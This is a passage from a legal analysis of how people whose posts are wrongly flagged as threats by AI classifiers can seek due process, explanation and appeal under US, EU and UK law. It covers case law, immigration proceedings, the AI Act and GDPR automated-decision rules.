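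An agency that saves each flagged post immediately has little reason to accept the objection, which some agencies may raise, that people could exploit gaps in the record by deleting a real threat and then demanding to see it. If the agency didn't save the post and can't recover it, no official can tell the student's joke from a bomb threat, and the flag shouldn't count against her. If her challenge succeeds on any ground, the agency should correct every copy of the flag and attach the full post.

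## Due process and appeal in the United States

Even if the student has the whole post, the definition in the prompt and the analyst's reasons, she still needs an official or a judge who must hear her case. In the United States, whether she has one depends mainly on what the government took from her and where she was at the time.

A person whose joke was flagged as a threat may have two kinds of complaint. The Constitution requires "due process", or fair procedure, when the government deprives someone of life, liberty or property, and under that rule she could complain that officials mistook her joke for a real threat. Under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, she could argue that the state may not punish what she said even if officials understood it correctly. Error rates matter to the due process complaint but have little bearing on the First Amendment one, because a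 government that punishes critics of a war is punishing lawful opinions even if its classifier identifies every critic correctly.

### Mathews v. Eldridge and the risk of error

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court had to decide how much procedure the government owed a man before it stopped his disability payments. It weighed three things, and courts still use the same test:

- the private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose
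- the risk that the existing procedure will take it by mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost.

In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Supreme Court held that the government could stop Eldridge's disability payments before giving him a full hearing, because he would get the money back if he won. It added that disability decisions rest mostly on doctors' reports, which an official can judge on paper.

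The second part of the test, the risk of a wrongful loss, should be measured by the share of punitive decisions that are wrong, not by the classifier's false positive rate. That share depends on the classifier's precision and on what reviewers do with the flags. In the earlier example, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate flagged 10,089 people, 90 of them correctly. Suppose analysts clear 95% of the wrong flags and uphold 90% of the correct ones, and the agency then cancels a benefit for everyone still flagged. It would cancel 581 people's benefits, 500 of them wrongly, so 86% of its decisions would be mistakes. If hearings held beforehand caught nine in ten of those mistakes, 581 hearings would keep 450 people from wrongly losing their benefits.

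Judges can apply the test without such figures, and the Court in *Mathews* was wary of them. The two sides offered reversal rates for the same programme ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted, and the Court said that bare statistics rarely measure the fairness of a procedure well. A lawyer who relies on an error rate should therefore be ready to explain its denominator and why the rate applies to people like the client.

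The Court also wrote that procedures should suit typical cases, not rare exceptions. An agency could use this against a dialect speaker by arguing that its system works well for nearly everyone. The speaker's best reply is to give the dialect's error rate separately, because 100,000 people with twice the usual risk are not a rare exception.

The test applies only if the government has taken something the Constitution protects. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had put a man's photograph on a flyer of "active shoplifters", although no court had convicted him. The Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not deprive him of liberty or property. A mistaken flag in the student's file may therefore give her no right to a hearing until somebody acts on it.

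Litigation over the No Fly List, which bars people from boarding planes, shows what courts may require when the government acts on a secret label. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge held that the process for challenging a listing was unconstitutional because the government would not tell people whether they were on the list or why. The government then began telling citizens and permanent residents whether they were listed and offered some of them a summary of the reasons. An appeals court accepted the new process in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), although officials still withheld some evidence on security grounds. Someone whom a language model flags for a threat might likewise receive a summary of the accusation but not the model's prompt or test results.

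### Benefits

People who already receive welfare have the strongest right to a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give them a hearing before cutting off their payments, because a family may have nothing to live on while it waits for a decision. The state must give notice with reasons, and recipients may speak in person, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must then decide using only the evidence from the hearing and explain the decision.

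Suppose a state stops someone's payments because a model flagged a post as a threat to a caseworker. The recipient can't question the model, so she should ask to question the analyst who upheld the flag and to see the original post and the classifier's test results. She can also argue that a joke's meaning depends on what the writer intended, and that an official can judge intent better in person than on paper. The state might reply that a post, like a doctor's report, can be judged on paper. That reply is fair when the rest of the post makes the meaning clear, as with the student's joke, but it is weaker for sarcasm among friends.

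*Goldberg* concerned people who were already receiving payments. The Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same right, though many lower courts have found that they do.

The Court has also decided who must prove that speech is lawful. To get a tax exemption, veterans in California once had to swear that they didn't advocate overthrowing the government, and the state put the burden of proof on them. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), reasoning that people who fear they can't prove their speech is lawful will avoid lawful speech too. The ruling supports an argument that an agency can't presume a flag is correct and make the recipient disprove it.

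Michigan's automated fraud findings show what can happen without a proper hearing. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS, which looked for mismatches between workers' and employers' records and could find a claimant guilty of fraud without human judgement. The system sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The state then demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed 22,427 automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong.

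In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the time limit for suing started when the agency seized the money, not when it sent the earlier notice. In 2022 it held that people could seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights under Michigan's constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. MiDAS didn't judge speech or use a language model, but a flag for hostile speech could become final in the same way if an agency sent its notice to an old address and treated silence as agreement.

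*K.W. v. Armstrong* is closer to a dispute over how a classifier works. Idaho used a formula to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities, and some budgets fell sharply. The state at first called the formula a trade secret. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process, partly because the state had built it on flawed data. The judge also held that people needed a better explanation of their budgets to challenge them. The ruling supports a demand by people whose speech is flagged for the system's test results as well as the reasons for the flag, since a clear explanation doesn't make an unreliable system reliable.

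Sellers may object that disclosure would reveal their trade secrets. A federal judge addressed this objection in 2017 in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, where teachers could lose their jobs over scores from a company's secret software. He let their due process claim go to trial because they had no way to check the scores. He suggested that a company could keep its secrets, but that the proper remedy would then be for the district to stop using the scores for such decisions. The case later settled.

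### Policing

A classifier can't apply the whole legal test for a criminal threat, because the test depends partly on the speaker's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the defendant had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. The Supreme Court held that a state can't convict someone of making threats merely because a reasonable person would find the words threatening. Prosecutors must also prove that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence.

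A classifier estimates how a text reads, but recklessness depends on what the writer knew. The student's sentence about forty emails is good evidence that she expected readers to get the joke. The law also protects political exaggeration. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), a young man told a rally that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was the president. The Court held that this was crude hyperbole and not a threat.

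*Counterman* limits convictions, but police need much less to investigate. They can read a public post and knock on a door without evidence of a crime. A brief forced stop requires reasonable suspicion based on specific facts, and an arrest or search requires probable cause, which the Court has described as a "fair probability". Judges refuse to turn these standards into percentages, but a flag with 0.9% precision can't amount to a fair probability.

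The Supreme Court has not ruled on how much weight a language model's flag carries, so lawyers will probably argue from older cases about anonymous tips and police dogs. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man at a bus stop had a gun. The Court held that the tip alone didn't justify stopping and frisking him, because police had no reason to think the caller reliable. The Court left open whether a tip about a bomb would need the same evidence of reliability, and prosecutors could cite that remark when the flagged speech is about blowing up an office.

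In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's alert can establish probable cause if the dog has done well in controlled tests, and that the defendant may challenge those tests. By analogy, an agency could defend some reliance on its classifier if it had run a sound test on similar posts, but would have little to offer without one. Even a classifier that tested well would still have low precision in mass screening.

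The best ground for a warrant is usually the post itself, and the flag adds almost nothing once an officer has read the whole post. The warrant is easier to challenge if the officer tells the judge that software "identified a threat to blow up a university office" and leaves out the emails. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can challenge a warrant if the officer lied or recklessly disregarded the truth, and many courts extend this to important omissions. Defendants may also get information about the technology. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant information about the face recognition system that had helped identify him.

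These protections mostly help people whom the state charges or arrests. People whom police only watch may never find out, and officials can impose smaller penalties without going to court. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project describes a July 2026 lawsuit alleging that Homeland Security stored data on people who observed its operations and retaliated against some by revoking their access to faster airport screening. The plaintiffs rely on the First Amendment and the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful or arbitrary agency decisions.

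### Immigration: abroad, revoked and in removal proceedings

A student whose joke is misread has different rights depending on their immigration status. In *Landon v. Plasencia* (1982), the Supreme Court repeated that someone seeking first-time entry to the country has no constitutional rights regarding their application. But it applied the *Mathews* test to Plasencia, a permanent resident returning from a short trip.

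If a consular officer abroad refuses the student a visa, courts will almost never check the facts. In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), an officer refused a visa to the Salvadoran husband of an American over suspected gang ties, and the couple believed that officials had misread his tattoos. The Court held that the wife had no constitutional right to have her husband admitted, so she couldn't demand a fuller explanation. If a refusal burdens an American's own constitutional rights, such as a professor's right to hear a foreign speaker, *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) allows a court to ask only whether the government had a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason". When officers refuse a visa on security grounds, the immigration statute doesn't require them to name the provision they relied on.

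The Secretary of State may revoke the visa of a student already in the United States "at any time, in his discretion". The statute requires notice to the Attorney General but doesn't mention notice to the student. In *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how officials recommended a "silent" revocation for Rümeysa Öztürk after compiling a report that included an opinion piece she had co-written. A court may review a revocation only if the government then tries to remove the person and has no other ground for doing so.

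Someone who loses a visa this way may therefore have to wait for the government to start a removal case. Lawyers challenging visa revocations in California objected in their *Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) that, on the government's reading of the statute, people "would have to subject themselves to detention and removal" before they could contest a revocation. They said Congress had intended a much narrower rule.

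A removal case offers the most procedural protection. The student would get a written charge, a hearing before an immigration judge, a chance to see and answer the evidence, and a lawyer if she could pay for one. The government would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that she is deportable. She could appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then petition a federal appeals court. The immigration judges and the Board are both part of the Justice Department.

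But the immigration judge may not have to decide whether her post was a joke. If the charge is that the Secretary revoked her visa, the government can prove it with the revocation notice.

The government can also use the "foreign policy ground", which makes people deportable if the Secretary has reasonable ground to believe that their presence or activities could have serious adverse consequences for foreign policy. The statute protects lawful beliefs, statements and associations, but the Secretary can override that protection by personally determining that someone's presence would compromise a "compelling" foreign policy interest. The power to revoke visas has no such protection. The court in California found only four known uses of the foreign policy ground between 1990 and 2025, none of them over speech in the United States.

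Mohsen Mahdawi, a permanent resident who took part in protests at Columbia University, has contested his removal on this ground. In April 2026 the Board held that it had no authority to question a determination that his lawful speech undermined foreign policy. On 4 December it overruled its precedent against deciding most constitutional questions, held that removing him wouldn't violate the First Amendment, and ordered his removal. This account comes from *Mohsen Mahdawi Appeals Deportation Order Based on Lawful Speech* (2026), published by the ACLU, whose lawyers represent him. He has petitioned the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, and the government can't remove him immediately while that petition is pending.

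The Center for Constitutional Rights (2026) used the same approach in an August brief to the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court in New Orleans. The brief argues that the foreign policy ground violates the First Amendment and that the charge rests on a policy another court has already set aside.

A regulation gives people who apply for immigration benefits inside the country an underused protection. Before USCIS refuses an application because of damaging information the applicant doesn't know about, it must disclose that information and let the applicant rebut it. The duty covers only information that the decision rests on, so an officer might not mention a flag that merely prompted a closer look. In *Patel v. Garland* (2022), the Supreme Court held that federal courts can't review factual findings behind refusals of discretionary relief such as a green card. An applicant could therefore be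 refused because an official mistook a joke for support for terrorism, and be unable to challenge that finding in court.

### Laws that keep these cases out of court

Congress has also limited when and where noncitizens can sue. In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia discussed four of these limits, all in Title 8 of the U.S. Code.

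| Provision | What it restricts | Why it didn't stop that lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| § 1201(i) | Review of a visa revocation outside a removal case | The plaintiff challenged a policy, not one person's revocation |
| § 1252(g) | Claims by or for a noncitizen over a decision to start a removal case, decide it or carry out the order | The plaintiff was an organisation, and nobody was trying to remove it |
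| § 1252(b)(9) | Review of questions arising from a removal, except in a petition to an appeals court | The organisation could never file such a petition |
| § 1252(f)(1) | Orders that "enjoin or restrain" the removal laws for a whole group | The court suspended the policy without ordering officials to do anything |

As a result, an organisation can sometimes challenge a policy that its members can't challenge in their own cases. The reasoning on § 1252(f)(1) rests on a June 2026 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. That decision binds only the federal trial court there.

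Individuals have had less success in court. In *Khalil v. President* (2026), the Third Circuit held that Mahmoud Khalil's legal objections had to wait for a petition against a final removal order, even if he was suffering irreparable harm. In July 2026, another appeals court ruled that a federal judge had lacked jurisdiction to release Mahdawi from detention, according to the ACLU. The government has a legitimate interest in avoiding two sets of lawsuits over one removal, but a person who wins after a year in the process has still lost that year and may have spent part of it in detention.

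### Four rulings on speech and surveillance

Organisations have won four rulings since September 2025. No appeals court appears to have decided the main issues in any of them by early December 2026.

The oldest case is *AAUP v. Rubio*. After a nine-day trial, the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2025) found that officials had acted "deliberately and with purposeful aforethought" to chill the speech of noncitizen members of two academic associations. The court considered the facts strong enough to meet a higher standard of proof than the case required. In January 2026 the judge declared the deportation policy unconstitutional and set it aside, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. He also gave the associations' members a quick way to challenge adverse changes to their immigration status, but the First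 Circuit suspended that part.

AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars*, a summary by one of the plaintiffs, describes the January decision as an order to stop arresting and deporting its members over their advocacy. This overstates the ruling, because the judge refused to issue an injunction, which officials can be held in contempt of court for disobeying. The associations are asking the First Circuit to add one. Their lawyers argue in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Urges Appeals Court to Uphold Ruling Invalidating Trump Policy* that the government denies having the policy while insisting that it may keep using the same powers in the same way. The government filed its latest brief on 29 October (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Government's Response and Reply*, 2026), and in late November the parties were waiting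 for a date to argue the case.

The July 2026 order concerns people who study or moderate online content. In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions for foreigners "complicit" in censoring Americans. That December it instructed consular officers by cable to search skilled-worker visa applicants' work histories, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances for fact-checking, content moderation and similar work. The department then took action against five people, including the heads of two research groups. On 14 July the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the policy probably discriminates by viewpoint, since people who want less moderation have no comparable reason to fear it. The court suspended the policy while the case continues, but did not restore anyone's visa or rule on any individual refusal.

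On 28 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on pro-Palestinian students in a case brought by Stanford University's student newspaper and an anonymous student. It held that the government violates the First and Fifth Amendments when it uses either the revocation power or the foreign policy ground against protected speech. Both sides had accepted the facts of the case. One staff member had held back an article about a vigil where Jewish and Palestinian families mourned the dead in Gaza together. According to *Judge deals blow to Donald Trump moves to deport pro-Palestinian activists*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the judge wrote that revoking a visa over speech singles it out for its "viewpoint or content".

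The Fifth Amendment claim matters most for classifiers because it concerns vague rules. Testimony in the Massachusetts trial showed that the head of the ICE unit that wrote reports on protesters received no definition of supporting a terrorist organisation. The senior consular official who recommended deportations never received guidance on what counts as antisemitism and relied on "a common understanding in our culture". The newspaper's lawyer argued that people couldn't know what was safe to say until the government punished somebody for it. The government replied that the Fifth Amendment did not require clearer rules in this setting. If the courts uphold that position, officials could use a model to look for "hostile" speech without ever defining the word.

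The fourth ruling is the only one about surveillance by software. On 1 October, Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the federal court in New York refused to dismiss the three unions' lawsuit, according to EFF (2026), which represents them. The unions rely on the First Amendment and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to EFF's *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025). Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, calls the ruling the unions' first major win in the case. This early ruling doesn't establish that any model flagged anyone, but the case can now move towards the exchange of evidence, where the unions could ask which tools the government uses and how often they are wrong.

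### How far visa discretion goes

The government's best argument starts with the text of the statute, in which Congress gave the Secretary of State discretion over visas and expressly allowed him, in some cases, to act on statements that an American could lawfully make. Foreign policy can require quick decisions based on secret information, which judges are poorly placed to second-guess. The government can also point to *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), in which the Supreme Court allowed the deportation of long-settled residents for past membership in the Communist Party. In the case about content moderation, the government cited *Mandel*, *Muñoz* and *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the last of which upheld a ban on entry from several countries under a very lenient test.

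In the Stanford case, government lawyers argued that whether a noncitizen's speech is protected depends on its content, and that even speech short of incitement might justify action. They gave the example of somebody "weighing in on a peace deal" under negotiation abroad, which is a common subject of newspaper columns.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia distinguished this policy from the cases on visa discretion, which mostly concern keeping people out. The policy also reached permanent residents and burdened an American organisation's own research and meetings. The court said the policy would probably fail even the lenient test, because officials can't turn lawful research into a legitimate reason for exclusion by calling it censorship. The judge contrasted the policy with the travel ban, which was neutral on its face and followed a worldwide review of how governments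 share information. He accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to silence Americans, but its lawyers couldn't connect the private researchers it had targeted to any such power.

The discretion argument is strongest against someone applying from abroad and weakest against a permanent resident, with a student on a visa in between. In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), the Supreme Court treated a permanent resident as having free speech rights. Trial courts have so far protected students already in the country, but the Board's ruling against Mahdawi suggests that even permanent residents may not be protected. Until the appeals courts settle the conflict, a lawyer can't promise a student on a visa that lawful speech is safe.

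### What M-25-21 requires

No federal statute gives people a general right to appeal an AI flag. The nearest substitute is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued to federal agencies in April 2025. It sets the extra duties that apply to "high-impact" AI, the category used in the Homeland Security inventory. Agencies had a year to meet its minimum requirements or stop using the system. They must:

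- test the system before deployment in conditions that resemble its real use, and assess its likely impact
- monitor its performance and train the staff who use it
- provide human oversight suited to the risk, with someone able to intervene
- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- seek feedback from users and the public.

If the State Department used a classifier as a principal basis for revoking visas, these duties would address many of the student's complaints. But an agency can avoid them by saying that an officer makes the decision and the flag is only a lead, as Homeland Security did for ELITE. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Small pilots can be exempt, and the memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems,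 city police or state welfare offices.

The right to appeal also doesn't help someone who never learns of a flag. Guidance from 2024 directed agencies to notify people harmed by certain AI-assisted decisions, but the list in M-25-21 contains no separate duty to notify. Mackler recommends giving anyone subject to AI-assisted enforcement notice and a chance to challenge the result.

Enforcement of M-25-21 is mostly internal. The budget office can press an agency to comply, and Congress or an inspector general can investigate. Mackler reports that Homeland Security's inspector general found the department hadn't done enough to show that its AI systems met the required safeguards. The memorandum gives a flagged person no right to sue, and the executive order behind it expressly disclaims creating one. A lawyer could still argue under the Administrative Procedure Act that an agency acted arbitrarily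 by ignoring its own safeguards. Courts sometimes hold agencies to internal rules that protect individuals, but no decision seems to have applied this principle to M-25-21. Using the memorandum to request test results and impact assessments is safer than building a whole case on it.

### What a flagged person can do

| Setting | What to try | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit cut | Request a hearing by the deadline in the notice, and ask for payments to continue until the decision | First-time applicants may have weaker rights |
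| Arrest or search | Ask for the whole post and the software's records; challenge a misleading warrant | Police can investigate for months without charging anyone |
| Visa refused abroad | Send the consulate the full post, or apply again | Courts almost never check the facts |
| Visa revoked in the US | Ask for the reasons and keep evidence; contest the revocation if a removal case follows | No court review before then |
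| Removal case | Raise every objection before the immigration judge, then appeal to the Board and a federal court | Possible detention, and a hearing that may not cover the post |
| Application to USCIS | Ask to see and rebut damaging information before the decision | Courts may be unable to correct a factual mistake |
| Flag on file only | Request the records; citizens and permanent residents can seek corrections under the Privacy Act | Exemptions for law enforcement, and no right to a hearing |

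Deadlines matter more than the strength of the argument in several of these settings. A person who ignores a benefits notice because the accusation is absurd can lose the right to a hearing, as many people did in Michigan. In a removal case, a court may refuse to consider an objection the lawyer never raised before the Board. The lawyer should therefore put the misreading, the missing context and the First Amendment claim on the record, even if the immigration judge says none of them can affect the outcome.

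Some people have no effective way to contest a flag. A first-time visa applicant abroad can send the consulate an explanation, but the consulate doesn't have to answer, and no court will hear the case unless an American's rights are at stake. A student who holds a visa can't use the Privacy Act to correct her file, since the Act generally covers only citizens and permanent residents. People who never learn that a model flagged them can't contest the flag, even if it led an officer to search their file until he found another reason to refuse them.

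## Explanation and appeal in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada

If the student had applied for a residence permit in an EU country, she could rely on two sets of rules that have no close American counterpart. The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, covers the software that flagged her, but the EU has postponed most of the Act's duties for such software. Data protection law, which covers automated decisions about her, therefore matters more today.

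### What the AI Act bans

The Act bans AI systems that predict, based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from personal data, for instance to predict their behaviour. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

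The ban doesn't cover most speech flags. It applies only to predictions of criminal offences, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out, so it wouldn't stop an immigration office from searching for "hostile attitudes". It also doesn't apply when software supports a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Police could argue that a post is such a fact, which is convincing if the post is itself a criminal threat, but not if a model reads 500 posts about football and food and infers from their tone that the writer may turn violent. Adding a trivial fact to the profile shouldn't be enough to avoid the ban, since the Commission wants any extra element to be "real, substantial and meaningful".

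A separate ban on social scoring can apply to benefits offices. One of the Commission's examples is a municipality that withdraws benefits from residents with low "trustworthiness" scores, which are based partly on late library books and too little volunteering. An office might also break this rule if it cut someone's housing benefit because a model scored their posts as hostile, since the posts have nothing to do with their housing.

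### What counts as high-risk

Most systems that flag people for what they write are lawful but "high-risk", a category with extra duties. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes policing, migration and public benefits. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* includes the example of a system that monitors posts and flags users for "potential extremist affiliation". The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* includes systems that flag visa applicants as security risks and tools that judge whether an asylum seeker's story is plausible. Annex III also covers systems that help authorities decide who is eligible for benefits, or whether to cut or reclaim payments. The examples don't bind courts, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were still out for consultation in May.

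Once an office attaches a classifier's flags to named applicants and uses them to decide whom to check, the classifier is flagging people, even if its seller tries to avoid the category by saying that it flags only posts. The Commission does treat some software that only picks out possibly illegal content, such as adverts linked to human trafficking, as outside the entry on evaluating evidence, but it warns that a similar tool could still be high-risk under another entry.

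Tools for minor preparatory tasks are exempt unless they profile people. The Commission counts translating interviews and writing neutral summaries as such tasks, although a translation once turned a greeting into a threat. A summary loses the exemption if it adds something the applicant didn't say, and components that are harmless alone become high-risk when an authority combines them to flag named people. It is less clear whether a summary of the student's post would stay exempt if it left out the forty emails but added nothing.

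### The duties and their dates

Under the Act, the developer of a high-risk system must test its accuracy, state the results in the instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The public authority using it must first assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. It must also assign trained staff who can overrule the system and know about automation bias, although evidence on human review shows that training alone may not be enough. The authority must tell people when a high-risk system is helping to decide their case, but police can often withhold this. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no maximum false positive rate, so it doesn't settle whether a classifier with 0.9% precision is acceptable.

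These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on crime prediction from profiling alone and on social scoring | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for new high-risk systems in policing, migration and benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
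| Duties for high-risk systems that public authorities already use by then | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | In principle since 2 August 2026, but see below |

Even the bans had little force at first. EU countries were still choosing regulators in May 2026, and the rules for enforcing the bans took effect only that August, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

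The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the right to an explanation. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a listed high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an authority bases the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

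It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the amendment postponed only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The student's lawyer could therefore ask for an explanation now. The immigration office could reply that the rule defining high-risk systems is in the postponed part. It could add that the Act doesn't yet apply to high-risk systems already in use unless their design changes significantly after December 2027. The second argument seems stronger because it rests on the amended text, but no court appears to have ruled on either.

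The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which includes a change of purpose. Rewriting a language-model classifier's prompt to search for "hostile attitudes" instead of threats could therefore bring the 2030 deadline forward. It is less clear whether a routine update to the model would count as a significant change.

The Act doesn't cover AI that a state uses exclusively for national security. If an intelligence service's model flagged the student and the immigration office received only the words "security concern", the Act might give her no rights over the model. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a system supplied for both national security and policing must comply, but that the Commission's guidelines don't explain how to distinguish the two purposes.

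The EU's register of high-risk systems won't help her lawyer much either, because entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. Developers who conclude that a listed system isn't high-risk must register it too, and regulators can ask for their reasoning. The 2026 amendment kept the duty to register but reduced the information developers have to supply.

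### Automated decisions under data protection law

According to the National Law Review, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from making fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless a condition is met, such as the person's consent or necessity for a contract. A law can also authorise such decisions if it includes safeguards. The rules are stricter for data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs, as posts often do.

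An immigration office challenged over an automated flag will usually reply that an official made the decision. The credit agency SCHUFA used a similar defence in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score, and the agency argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people could be left without an explanation, since the lender often can't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

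The same reasoning could apply to a contractor or another agency that sends flags to an immigration office. The flag looks like the real decision if officials refuse nearly everyone who is flagged, but not if they read the posts and clear most flags. SCHUFA concerned private contracts, and the Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", so lawyers will need records of how often officials overrule the software.

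A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, deals with what an explanation must contain. A phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The explanation must enable her "to understand and challenge" the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, adds that she must be able to tell which of her data the system used.

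Handing over a formula or an algorithm isn't enough to explain a decision, as Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains. The EU's Court of Justice suggested that saying how different data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's rights, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*.

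A good explanation would tell the student which post was flagged, what definition the prompt used, what threshold applied, and whether the model still flags the post when given her sentence about the emails. The model's written reasons probably wouldn't satisfy the Court by themselves, because they may not describe what produced the flag.

In *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 case on air-passenger screening, the Court held that authorities can't use self-learning systems that change the screening criteria or their weights without human review, because EU law requires the criteria to be fixed in advance. It also warned that people can't challenge a match effectively if nobody can explain how the system reached it. Authorities may keep the criteria secret at first, but the person must be able to understand how they work, and a court must be able to examine them. The Commission stresses that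 the staff who check each match must also use objective criteria.

That ruling doesn't ban language models from immigration offices, because it concerns passenger data and a model with fixed settings doesn't change its own criteria. But the Court's worry about unexplained matches applies equally to flagged speech. An office also has a similar problem of control if it rents a model that the owner updates without notice.

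A separate directive covers police work. Its Article 11 bans solely automated decisions that harm or significantly affect a person, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. It also forbids profiling that discriminates based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. But the directive's right of access doesn't mention the logic of an automated decision, so a suspect can't rely on *Dun & Bradstreet* in the same way. Police can also restrict access to protect an investigation.

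Article 86 could fill part of this gap. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that the article's practical impact may be limited because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right. But Article 86 has a clear advantage for speech flags because it covers decisions that an official makes on the basis of a flag, so the person flagged needn't prove that the software decided alone.

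### A residence application in the EU

If the immigration office refuses the student a permit because it considers her a threat to public security, the law on foreign students in most EU countries requires it to give her written reasons and tell her where to appeal and by when. If the written reasons mention only "online activity", she can ask the office for her data under the GDPR, although national law may let the office withhold security information.

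The student can appeal to the court or authority named in the letter. In *Fahimian* (2017), which concerned another student, an Iranian who wanted to do a doctorate in Germany, the Court of Justice gave authorities wide discretion to decide who threatens public security. But they need a "sufficiently solid factual basis", and a national court must check that they have one. An excerpt with only half of a joke shouldn't meet that standard, so the student's best evidence is again the whole post.

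She can also complain to the national data protection authority, which can order the office to correct her file but can't grant her a permit. The GDPR gives her the right to have wrong data corrected and incomplete data completed, which covers a mistaken account match, a bad translation or a missing sentence. An official's view that she is dangerous is harder to correct this way, so she has to contest it in the appeal.

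A person flagged by the police may not be allowed to see the flag. The data protection authority can then check the file on their behalf, though it may tell them only that it has done so. The police directive also requires forces to separate facts from personal assessments as far as possible. The file should therefore record "she wrote this sentence" as a fact and "she may be violent" as an assessment.

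These rules may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes amendments to the AI Act that are already law. The Commission has also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, a change still under negotiation in August 2026.

### United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rule on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make most significant decisions by software alone if they offer safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision and let her respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". British courts may consider SCHUFA when they interpret this phrase, but they don't have to follow it.

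The stricter approach still applies to decisions based even partly on sensitive data, including political opinions and religious beliefs. Software can make those decisions alone only in narrow circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. A flag for "extremist" speech will often involve such data, but one for the student's joke about the registrar probably won't, so the more permissive rule would apply to her.

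Police follow parallel rules with a further exception. They can skip the safeguards when necessary, for instance to protect an investigation or public security, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This provides a check on the software, but it doesn't give the suspect a chance to explain a misread message, such as a joke.

The Home Office, which runs the immigration system, can also withhold personal data if disclosure would probably harm immigration control. It has to judge this case by case. The exemption doesn't remove the right to have inaccurate data corrected, but the student can't ask for a correction if she doesn't know what is in the file.

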